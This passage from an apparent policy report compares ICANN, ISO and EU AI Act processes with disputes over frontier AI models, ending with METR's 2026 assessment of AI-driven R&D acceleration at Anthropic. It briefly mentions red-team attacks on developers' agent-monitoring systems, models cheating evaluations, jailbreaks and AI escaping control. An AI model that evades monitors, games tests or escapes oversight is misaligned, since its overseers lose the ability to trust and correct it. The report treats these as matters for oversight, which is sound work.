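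Both sides could object to relying on these request counts. A million requests from misconfigured home routers might be harmless, while a handful from a hospital could matter a great deal. Applicants complained that ICANN was delaying safe domain endings, and VeriSign argued that a low count didn't make an ending safe. They disagreed about method, and more data of the same kind would not have settled the dispute.

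ICANN postponed .corp and .home indefinitely in October 2013 and hired another consultancy, JAS Global Advisors, to design a solution for the other new endings. In early 2014 JAS concluded that collisions in the new endings would resemble ones that already happened elsewhere in the DNS. It recommended reserving .corp, .home and .mail permanently. For the rest it proposed "controlled interruption", in which the registry would answer requests with a special address, 127.0.53.53, for 120 days. That address points back to the user's own computer, so no data would reach a stranger, and an administrator who noticed it could search for the number and find an explanation.

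CircleID's *Verisign Preliminary Comments on ICANN Name Collisions Phase One* (2014) sets out VeriSign's objection that nobody had tried this at such a scale, with hundreds of domain endings changing from returning an error to returning an unfamiliar address. VeriSign had itself replaced the same error message when it launched Site Finder without warning, but its objection was reasonable. ICANN was also proposing to use wildcards temporarily, after refusing to let Tralliance use them for a different purpose.

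The SSAC had its own criticisms in June 2014. It wanted several short interruptions, with breaks so that an affected business could recover, and it asked ICANN to compare other ways of warning users. JAS had proposed emergency action only when a collision endangered human life, but the SSAC thought threats to national security, critical infrastructure or major economic activity should also qualify.

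ICANN's board committee adopted the plan on 30 July 2014, shortening the interruption to 90 days but keeping it continuous and retaining the narrow rule for emergencies. The committee acted before all the evidence was public. JAS had discovered a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows during its research and withheld some details until Microsoft fixed it in February 2015. Withholding them was responsible, but it meant outsiders could not fully check the advice when the committee made its decision. A panel examining an AI model's ability to write malicious software would often have the same problem.

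Over the following years ICANN added more than a thousand domain name endings and received only a few dozen reports of collisions. The low number is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that little went wrong, because an office worker whose printer stopped working would have had to trace the fault to a new ending and know to report it to ICANN.

In November 2017 the board asked the SSAC for a fuller investigation, which became the Name Collision Analysis Project. Three months later the board closed the remaining applications for .corp, .home and .mail and offered full refunds, almost six years after the applicants had paid. ICANN's *NCAP Study 1 Report* (2020) reviewed earlier work, starting with the wildcards of 2003. A second study, finished in 2024, recommended that experts assess each proposed ending individually. They would consider the number of requests, how many different networks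 sent them, how varied they were and what public sources revealed about their causes. ICANN also reserved .internal for private networks in 2024, which gives companies a safe ending to use.

ICANN scheduled the next application round to open on 30 April 2026, with a Technical Review Team to judge the collision risk. Domain Incite reports that one applicant, Unstoppable, complained that a version of the rules let evaluators consider unspecified "qualitative" factors as well as traffic data. Unstoppable's head of operations, Michael Campagnolo, asked ICANN to publish examples before applications opened. Domain Incite suspects the company wanted to know whether evaluators would count matching names in naming systems outside ICANN's.

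Interisle's experience shows why a count alone is not enough, but Campagnolo's request was also reasonable, because applicants risk a lot of money and can't prepare for a test without knowing what the judges will consider. Publishing worked examples would give them some warning while leaving the experts free to notice a danger that doesn't show up in the traffic data.

### Appealing against ICANN

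Someone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask for an Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its own bylaws or articles of incorporation. They don't redo the technical evaluation. If ICANN's Registry Services Technical Evaluation Panel (RSTEP) misunderstood how mail servers work, a registry would have to show that the board violated a bylaw by relying on the mistake, such as the duty to treat applicants fairly.

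The first independent review to reach a decision concerned .xxx, a domain for pornography that ICM Registry had applied to run in 2004. ICANN's board voted in 2005 to negotiate a contract, but rejected the application in 2007, partly because it doubted that the adult industry supported the idea. ICM filed for review in June 2008. In February 2010 the arbitrators ruled by two to one that the board had already found that ICM met the requirement for industry support, and that the board's reversal was not consistent with neutral, objective and fair decision-making.

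The case took 20 months and cost about $478,000 in arbitrators' and administrative fees, which ICANN had to pay. Both sides also had their own lawyers. According to ICANNWiki, the ruling was only advisory under the bylaws of the time. The board considered it in March 2010 and signed a contract with ICM a year later. ICANN has since made such rulings binding.

Arbitrators may still leave the underlying question to the board. A rival bidder for .web complained that VeriSign had secretly financed the winner of a 2016 auction. After two and a half years, the arbitrators ruled in 2021 that ICANN had broken its bylaws by failing to decide whether the arrangement was allowed, and sent that question back to ICANN. An evaluator that brought a similar appeal against an AI body might spend two years proving that the body had ignored its evidence, and then have to return to the same body for a decision.

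### How close the precedent is

The Tralliance case resembles a ruling on a frontier model more closely than anything in the OECD's or the IETF's record. Experts with no current stake examined one company's plan and published their reasons on time, and a board that could enforce the result decided before launch. Because Tralliance had to wait for that decision, it could not benefit from delay as VeriSign did when its service ran while others argued about it.

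The comparison is weaker when it comes to the parties involved. RSTEP advises ICANN on whether to grant permission, and it has no procedure for one registry to bring a case against another. In the Site Finder dispute, ICANN was both VeriSign's opponent and the decision-maker. A dispute between two frontier developers would need a panel and a host organisation with no reason to favour either developer.

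RSTEP could work quickly partly because the IETF had already written the standards and programs all over the world relied on the same error message, so the panel could compare the wildcard with a clear baseline of normal behaviour. AI evaluators have no such baseline, so a panel asked to decide whether a model is "safe" would have to invent the standard.

The panel's reasoning about uncertainty would also be hard to apply to frontier AI. The panel counted it against Tralliance that nobody could test every application, which made sense when the benefit was a slightly better error page. Nobody can test every use of a frontier model either, so a panel that reasoned the same way could reject every new model, including ones that would do a great deal of good.

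Within days of Site Finder's launch, people with no connection to VeriSign could see its effects and describe exactly what had broken. Name collisions happened inside private networks, where few people would recognise them, and ICANN spent more than a decade working out how to assess the risk. Some AI disputes would resemble Site Finder, for example if a model's agents began attacking real websites. A dispute about whether a model could help a novice make a virus would be much more like name collisions, except that waiting for reports of harm would be far more dangerous.

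ICANN's rulings also depend on contracts that registries badly want to keep. VeriSign thought the SSAC was biased, the evidence poor and the demand unlawful, but it still switched Site Finder off within about a day. A frontier developer would be unlikely to comply with a voluntary panel it distrusted as much, unless it had already signed an agreement that made refusing worse for it than complying.

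## Formal standards votes and the EU code of practice for AI models

Unlike ICANN, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) can't use contracts to enforce their decisions, though governments and large customers often require products to meet their standards. In 2018 an ISO/IEC working group refused to adopt two NSA encryption methods, largely because the agency wouldn't explain why it thought they were secure. The group had to judge a safety claim while the organisation making it held much of the evidence, as would often happen in a dispute with a frontier developer.

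The European Union has tried two ways of writing rules for AI. A formal standards committee missed its August 2025 deadline for rules on high-risk uses and is still working on them. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for the most capable models in just over nine months.

### How ISO and IEC vote

ISO and IEC share a committee for information technology, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. A company or campaign group has to take part through one of these bodies. Experts nominated by the national bodies write a draft and revise it until they think it is ready for a vote. A national body that votes against the draft has to give its reasons, and the draft's editors have to respond.

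ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. If consensus on a draft is unclear, a two-thirds majority may be enough to move it forward. The rule therefore combines a judgement about objections, like the IETF's, with a vote.

The next vote is stricter. According to ISO (2020), national bodies have 12 weeks to vote, and a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. ISO doesn't count abstentions, so a small group of countries can decide the result if the others abstain. This happens often, because many national bodies lack the expertise to judge every draft and either abstain or approve by default.

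The rules in ISO/IEC (2024) allow appeals against a technical committee and against the management board above it. A national body can appeal on technical as well as procedural grounds, which ICANN's independent review doesn't allow. But an expert who loses an argument can appeal only by persuading a national body to take up the case.

### Two ciphers from the NSA

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, block ciphers it had designed for devices with very little computing power. A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of a fixed size. In October 2014 the working group began considering whether to add Simon and Speck to an ISO/IEC standard for such devices.

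The fullest account is Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. Both took part as experts and are very critical of the NSA, so it presents one side's version. They also reconstructed at least one discussion from memory.

Cryptographers who propose a new cipher normally publish a design rationale, which explains the attacks they tried and why they expect the cipher to resist them. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* calls this "mandatory best practice". The NSA published no rationale with its ciphers Simon and Speck. In October 2015 Louis Wingers, one of the designers, told the working group that providing one wasn't the designers' job, and that outside researchers were unlikely to find anything new.

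The group had a particular reason to want more. In November 2005 ISO had standardised Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. Computers use random numbers to create secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose Dual EC's constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. Nobody has publicly produced that number, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 convinced most cryptographers that the NSA had built in a backdoor. Ashur and Luykx recall an NSA representative describing Dual EC as the "elephant-in-the-room" and saying that the agency had apologised and it was time to move on.

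Two of the ciphers' designers also edited the ISO draft, so they were in charge of answering criticism of their own work. When experts questioned the ciphers' security in early 2016, the editors replied that the decision to include them "has already been made". But the report of the meeting they relied on didn't address whether to include the ciphers, and two of the four countries that had responded by then, Norway and Germany, opposed including them.

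The group made more progress on block size. A cipher with 64-bit blocks becomes unsafe after encrypting about 2³² blocks, or roughly 34 gigabytes, with one key, because repeated blocks start to reveal information. Researchers demonstrated a practical attack based on this in 2016. The editors had already agreed to drop the 48-bit versions, and in April 2017 they dropped every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits. This weakened the case for the ciphers, because the NSA had promoted them mainly for the efficiency of the small versions.

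### An argument about safety margins

A block cipher repeats a simple scrambling step many times, and each repetition is called a round. Designers include more rounds than the best known attack can break, and the extra rounds are the safety margin. In June 2017 the NSA finally published what it called a design rationale. The designers said every version had a margin of more than 25%.

The ISO experts tried to check this using the designers' figures. The version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and the shortest key has 68 rounds, and the basic attack worked up to 37. The designers allowed 50% more for a known way of strengthening the attack, and attackers can usually add a round at each end. That makes 37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds, which leaves a margin of 10.5 rounds, or 15%.

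The designers replied that they had offered 50% as a very cautious upper limit and that 25% was more accurate. At 25%, the attack reaches 37 × 1.25 + 2 = 48.25 rounds, and the margin is 29%. The dispute over this version therefore depended on one percentage, and the designers supported theirs with published research and with internal analysis that the experts could not examine. The correction did not improve the margins for Speck, which the experts calculated to be no more than about 18%.

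The NSA's position had some merit. Academics had studied the ciphers for four years without breaking a full version, and ML-KEM earned much of its reputation through the same kind of scrutiny. But the designers made it hard to give them the benefit of the doubt. When the experts asked how they had chosen the number of rounds, the editors said that any native English speaker would understand the document, and refused to elaborate.

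The experts also asked whether the NSA knew of attacks that outsiders hadn't found, and the editors refused to answer. One could hardly expect an intelligence agency to list its secret methods, but the NSA was asking other countries to rely on a cipher that those methods might break.

### Three ballots and a cancellation

The national bodies voted three times on whether to advance the draft. Each meeting covered the ballot that had closed a few months before.

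| Meeting | For | Against | Share in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Another 26 countries abstained in the first ballot, and the draft fell one vote short of two-thirds. After a year of argument, almost nobody had changed their mind, but the draft passed two-thirds in the second ballot. The working group decided that sustained opposition remained and sent it out again. Advancing the draft would probably have achieved little, since 32% of the votes were against and the next stage allows at most a quarter.

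In April 2018 the editors asked for a fourth ballot. The 16 countries at the meeting in Wuhan voted instead on whether to continue the project. Eight chose to cancel it, four wanted another ballot and four abstained. The parent committee later ratified the cancellation, about three and a half years after the study of the ciphers began.

The group decided only that, on the information available, Simon and Speck didn't have enough support to become a standard. It stressed that it had made no statement about whether they were secure. An AI body could sensibly copy this kind of verdict. If a developer withholds the evidence behind a safety claim, a panel can find that the developer hasn't supported the claim, without having to prove it false.

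The NSA still got Simon and Speck into other ISO standards. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using both in radio tags, which shops and warehouses attach to goods. According to Genorma, a different subcommittee is responsible for the Simon standard, and ISO confirmed it in April 2024. A buyer who knows only that a cipher has an ISO standard may not know that ISO's cryptography experts rejected the cipher for a different standard.

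### The European committee on AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It leaves much of the technical detail to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. If the European Commission approves a JTC 21 standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law. A JTC 21 standard can therefore matter far more to a company than an ordinary ISO standard.

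Only the 34 national standards bodies vote. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were following JTC 21's work as observers. EU law also recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The workers' representative is the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

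ETUC leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several of the groups that write the standards. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in all of these groups. The small-business organisation perhaps has the most useful position, because it runs the group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management.

ETUC is unimpressed by its formal rights. In slides for a January 2026 event, published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), it says it can vote only through national bodies and doesn't have 34 experts to send to them. It can also submit an opinion on a draft, a right it describes as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". Its funding is also limited. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all kinds of standards, compared with €1.37 million for ANEC.

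Nobody outside the committee can easily check which interests dominate it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated it. The European Commission responded by citing a survey by the inclusiveness task group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the membership list shows only which national body nominated each person. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's employers without consent when they use information from meetings. The IETF's mailing list is public, so Bernstein could identify government employees in the ML-KEM dispute.

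The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November on a complaint that took 16 months, found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The Commission had resisted applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules because they would exclude AI companies and their expertise. This is a fair reason not to ban company employees, but a weak reason not to publish who employs them.

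### What JTC 21 disagreed about

One dispute was over whether companies could use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission decided that they couldn't, finding that the standard and the Act define risk in fundamentally different ways. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a company could manage its risk of being sued very well and still do little for the job applicants its software wrongly rejects.

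The European Commission also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Under the checklist it used, tests should be reproducible and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A record-keeping rule can meet those criteria much more easily than a test of an AI model can. The three government institutes, for example, got different scores when they tested the same version of Llama.

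Euronews (2025) reported in April 2025 that the standards due that August would not be ready until 2026. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay partly to the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee and partly to the lack of existing standards to build on. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted emergency measures to finish the work by the last quarter of 2026. Small groups of experts who were already active would complete six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without the usual final vote if it did well in its public enquiry, a consultation that includes a vote by national bodies.

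ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that some of the committee's experts objected and that the chair drew up a plan that took account of their concerns. Small drafting groups are quicker, but they favour people whose employers pay them to attend every meeting. A union that relies on the final vote to mobilise friendly national bodies also loses that opportunity if the vote is skipped. CEN and CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes plans to make direct publication the normal route for European standards, with a final vote only if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry.

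Progress since then has been uneven. The experts agreed unanimously on a draft for quality management in October 2025, and the enquiry on it closed in January 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), only in mid-May. Even after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission has to review it before companies can rely on it for legal purposes. A member state or the European Parliament can object to the substance of a standard the Commission has cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

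Meanwhile the EU has postponed the law's main requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A company that didn't want the rules benefited from each month of disagreement in JTC 21, whichever side it took, and nobody there had to vote for a delay.

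### How the EU wrote its code for frontier models

Most of JTC 21's work concerns how people use AI. The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, including a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A code of practice explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

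The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society joined the process, which began on 30 September 2024. They could comment on drafts and attend meetings but had no vote. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and a final version on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the legal deadline of 2 May.

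Outside evaluation was among the most disputed safety provisions. The November draft would have required developers to ensure enough independent expert testing, by the AI Office or other qualified evaluators, before releasing a model with systemic risk. Industry groups objected that the AI Act doesn't require outside testing. Their objection had some basis in the Act's introductory text, which refers to "internal or independent external testing" and so suggests that developers may choose. But many safety researchers and civil society groups thought a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own model.

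The chairs kept the requirement but added exceptions. Under the March draft, developers had to obtain an independent assessment of a model's systemic risks before releasing it, unless the model was about as safe as one that had already gone through the process or they couldn't find a qualified assessor. The final version keeps both exceptions. A developer that relies on the second must have searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

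The final version also narrowed the role of outsiders, who now evaluate the model rather than assess its systemic risks more broadly, as in the March draft. An evaluator might therefore measure how well a model can hack, while the developer decides how likely criminals are to use it and whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders help establish the facts, but the developer chooses the evaluator and keeps the decision about the threshold.

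Civil society fared worse on the list of risks. The first draft listed six: hacking, weapons such as viruses and nuclear bombs, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final code requires every signatory to assess four: hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that a model doesn't pose them. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest at how the drafts treated threats to reliable information.

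The chairs could reasonably argue that discrimination usually depends on how a company uses a model and that other laws cover it. Critics could answer that a flaw in one very popular model would spread to thousands of products. The chairs had to decide, and people who disagreed could only submit another comment.

### Developers' access to the chairs

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that developers had privileged access. The AI Office had invited developers to special workshops with the chairs. Most other participants joined large online meetings, where they often had little chance to speak and could mainly submit written questions or vote for other people's.

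The Commission argued in its defence that developers would have to carry out the code and knew whether a proposed measure was practical. The law itself gives developers a special position by letting the AI Office invite them to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". The AI Office also shared summaries of the workshops with the other participants.

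The chairs needed information that developers had, such as how long an outside test takes to arrange. But in a separate workshop, there may be nobody in the room who can challenge what developers say. If a developer claimed that it couldn't give evaluators more time without delaying a launch, METR or UK AISI would be well placed to say whether that was true, but they could challenge the claim less effectively from a summary afterwards than in the room.

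The effect of the access is hard to measure. Industry groups wanted the outside-testing requirement removed, and it became weaker between the first draft and the last, but it survived. Some changes that developers asked for may also have been right.

### Who signed

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but no Chinese developers. Google signed despite warning that the code and the AI Act could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to other parts of the code, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

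Nearly all the leading Western developers thus accepted a requirement for outside evaluation that their own trade groups had opposed. The chairs' reputations alone probably wouldn't have persuaded them. Signing gave them a clearer way to comply with a law that would apply to them anyway, so the code is a poor guide to what they would accept from a purely voluntary body.

Developers could refuse to sign, which also gave them an advantage while the chairs were writing the code. A code that no major developer signed would have been nearly useless, so the chairs had good reason to keep the companies willing to sign. Civil society groups had no comparable threat, and the code kept its full legal effect when Reporters Without Borders, a critic, walked out.

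### Votes compared with appointed drafters

The code's chairs took 283 days, while ISO spent three and a half years on a much narrower subject, the two ciphers Simon and Speck. The chairs could accept a good argument from one participant without waiting for 20 countries to agree, and didn't have to accept a bad one because a hundred identical comments made it. Most of the chairs also knew the subject, whereas more than half of the countries in the first ballot on the ciphers expressed no opinion.

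In the ISO process, eight sceptical countries could block a proposal from a powerful government agency even though it had nearly twice as many votes in favour. Participants in the EU process, by contrast, had no way to block a provision. Only the Commission and the EU's member states could overrule a chair who misunderstood the evidence, by declining to approve the finished code. The quality of the code therefore depended heavily on whom the AI Office had appointed as chairs.

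Appointed experts seem better suited to factual disputes about a model, provided they publish their reasons and answer the main objections, as ISO's editors are supposed to. Votes make more sense for setting thresholds, but countries might not be the right voters. A national standards body can represent a country's companies and public authorities without consulting its hospital workers or software users.

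### From a rule to a disputed model

The chairs settled a rule but have no authority to apply it. Suppose a developer releases an updated model without outside evaluation because it considers the model as safe as the previous one, and an evaluator replies that the update is much better at hacking. The code defines what counts as similarly safe, but somebody still has to use the test results to compare the two models and decide whether the update qualifies. The chairs' thousand participants have no standing panel to refer the dispute to.

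Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission is responsible for ruling on AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Act also has a multistakeholder body, the Advisory Forum, which can advise the Commission but can't rule on a model. In November 2026, the Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views.

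The code requires "adequately qualified" evaluators, a phrase that, like the OECD's "unreasonable safety risk", could be disputed later. For example, a developer might hire a small consultancy that has never tested a model for hacking ability. By the time anyone disputed whether the consultancy was qualified, the parties would know which answer helps them, and the model might be days from release.

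ISO had the opposite problem with Simon and Speck. It was judging named products, but a single yes-or-no ballot combined several questions: how large the safety margins were, how large they needed to be, and whether to trust the NSA. A country could have voted no over any of them. If the working group had agreed on a minimum margin and a way of calculating it before looking at any cipher, the designers would have had to publish their calculation or withdraw in 2015, and the national bodies would have voted on a much narrower question.

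## Access to evidence held by competing companies

ISO's experts rejected Simon and Speck as standards without deciding whether the ciphers were secure. But a panel that has to decide who is right about a frontier model needs the evidence, and the developer holds nearly all of it. In 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access that METR called unprecedented. METR reached an answer, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version.

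### What each level of access can settle

Anyone with an account can help settle some disputes. If an evaluator says that a jailbreak defeats a released model's safeguards, a panel can try the jailbreak on the public product. The public product is much less useful for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model that refuses to answer questions about viruses may still be able to answer them. To measure the ability, an evaluator needs a version with some of the safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other this kind of access in 2025.

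A panel also needs transcripts, since a score doesn't show whether the model cheated or the grading software made a mistake. But even a complete set of transcripts might not settle AISI's disagreement with Anthropic about why newer models attack less often. A panel would want to know how Anthropic changed its training after Mythos 5. Ideally it would also get a copy of a newer model saved before the change, so it could run both versions through the same exercises.

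Other disputes are about the company more than the model. A developer's ability to notice one of its own agents misbehaving depends on monitoring software that outsiders can't see. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking such systems, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. A researcher from Redwood Research joined the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises exposed new weaknesses.

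Reading a company's documents takes fewer resources but reveals less. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with weaknesses in its sample size, questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR could therefore tell that the report's support for its conclusion was inadequate, but not whether the conclusion was wrong.

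Even access to every file at a company wouldn't settle a threshold dispute.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. It worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

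Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The list includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR relied on Anthropic's records for those models' test scores.

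METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks varied, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. With models from every developer included, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this difference might arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

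METR also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace had exactly doubled and AI explained 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace.

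In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

A 12-fold speedup in researchers' work can be consistent with a twofold speedup in improving models. Suppose researchers' work takes up 55% of the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for training runs takes up the rest. If AI makes the work 12 times faster but doesn't shorten the waiting, the whole process takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about 0.5, of the original time, so the company improves its models only about twice as fast.

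METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

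Redactions don't always matter this much. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Sato, who works there, afterward listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of this material affected the conclusions.

### The argument over Anthropic's August report

On the same day, METR also criticised what Anthropic had told the public in August. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August report covered events only up to 15 July. The August report described an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. An evaluator who could test only released models would therefore have underestimated how capable Anthropic's models were.

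METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about wording. In the public report, Anthropic described the boost from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also said it seemed plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

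METR was right about that. A figure of 1.97 is below two, but few readers of the public sentence would have guessed that the company was so close to two or so unsure, and nobody could have spotted the problem from the public version alone.

The larger disagreement is harder to settle from what METR published. Its estimate of a doubling describes October, so it can't show which side of the threshold the models were on in July. It also measures how fast the models improved for any reason, including hiring, while Anthropic's sentence was about AI's contribution. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than her employer, and Mowshowitz quotes her reading that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

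On 10 November, five days after METR's criticism, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows either basis. Anthropic therefore did not concede that its July models had crossed the threshold, and neither it nor METR could appeal to anyone with the power to settle that disagreement.

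Anthropic has not disputed METR's main estimate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a committee of British MPs dated 4 December, says that the company broadly agrees with the conclusions. White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

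The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee. This is a strong reply because Anthropic's stated fear is that the information would help other developers, and a parliamentary committee isn't building a rival model, although it could leak the information.

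### What outsiders can check for themselves

Outsiders can still find some support in public data for the acceleration METR reports, but they must rely on METR to know how long it has lasted and how much of it came from AI. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of released models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

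METR depends on developers for access, which gave it a reason to be polite, so its willingness to criticise the August report counts in its favour. Anthropic's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and investors may like fast progress. Its chief executive had also been arguing that AI was moving too quickly, a view the estimate supports.

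Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle the dispute. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. Giving the same files to another team and comparing the results, as laboratories do in a ring trial, would be a good way to find out how much the answer depends on METR's judgement. METR's work took roughly 27 person-weeks, so repeating it would cost a frontier developer very little.

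Anthropic's 2027 releases should provide another check on whether its models are improving twice as fast. But they won't show how much of any acceleration AI caused, and a panel that had to rule before a release couldn't wait for them.

METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before the assessment came out, explains why this is a problem even for people who trust the evaluator. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra argues that researchers can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements. A panel that ruled on secret evidence might settle one dispute correctly, but later panels couldn't learn much from its reasoning.

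### How much assurance an audit can give

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular audits in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety claims. Some of them work for evaluators that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
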